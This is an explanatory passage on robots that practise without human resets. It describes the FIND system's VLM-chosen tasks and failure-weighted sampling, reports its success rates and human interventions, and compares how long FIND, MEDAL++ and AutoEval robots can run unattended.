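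Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, trained a policy this way on eight tasks. Their system, FIND, follows work from 2021 in which Abhishek Gupta and others linked compatible tasks. A robot that could restore any scene, they argue, would already have much of the skill it was supposed to learn. FIND therefore takes the scene as it is:

1. A vision-language model looks at the table and picks out the tasks that are possible now, from a list that people wrote.
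2. Software chooses one of them at random, favouring those with low recent success rates.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The model compares pictures from before and after the attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

If *p̂* is the success rate over a task's last 20 attempts, the task's weight is

$$w = \max(\varepsilon,\ 1-\hat p)$$

where ε is a small number that keeps mastered tasks in rotation. Suppose the robot can now hang up a mug, stack two cubes or open a drawer, with recent success rates of 50%, 60% and 90%. The weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so it practises hanging the mug half the time.

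FIND limits the damage from a missed reset in two ways. It checks the scene again before each task, so it does not rely on the last attempt having ended as planned. And if the cube is in the bowl in both pictures, the model can detect that the robot did not put it there.

The eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other: filling and emptying a bowl, stacking and unstacking cubes, opening and closing a drawer, and hanging up a mug and taking it down. Averaged over five training runs, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. People measured these rates in separate tests but gave no rewards during practice. The model's estimate at the end was 70.4%, so it does not seem to have overestimated the robot's progress.

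Before training, Fang and colleagues compared five general models on 100 scenes and 100 pairs of pictures. They chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which identified the possible tasks correctly in 96% of the scenes and judged success correctly for every pair. A perfect score on 100 pairs is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and choosing the best of five models on the same examples slightly inflates the chosen model's score.

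In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to restore the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, and in 7 it could not separate objects that had become wedged together. An object had left the robot's reach in only 2 cases. In the other 28, the robot mostly lacked the skill to recover, and choosing another task was meant to make that skill less necessary.

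People also wrote the rules for which tasks each scene allows. Fang and colleagues do not describe an automatic call for help, so a person apparently had to notice when practice could not continue. They acknowledge that the approach may not suit tasks that leave the robot with nothing useful to do next. For example, no second task can restore a cable tie that the robot has cut.

### How long a robot can be left alone

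FIND's robot needed help every 12 minutes on average, MEDAL++'s about once an hour, and AutoEval's about once every eight hours. These figures come from different tasks, and AutoEval's robot had the advantage of fixed policies and a table arranged to prevent accidents.

If calls for help come at random, a robot that needs help once every eight hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through an eight-hour night without any. At one call an hour, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. An unattended robot therefore has to detect when it should stop. When AutoEval's resets keep failing, its robot waits for a person, which loses time but doesn't add false results. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even with slow responses at night, the robot would still provide about 19 hours of testing a day. MEDAL++ has no such check, so if a cloth snags at midnight, its two policies may keep alternating on the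 snagged cloth until somebody arrives in the morning.
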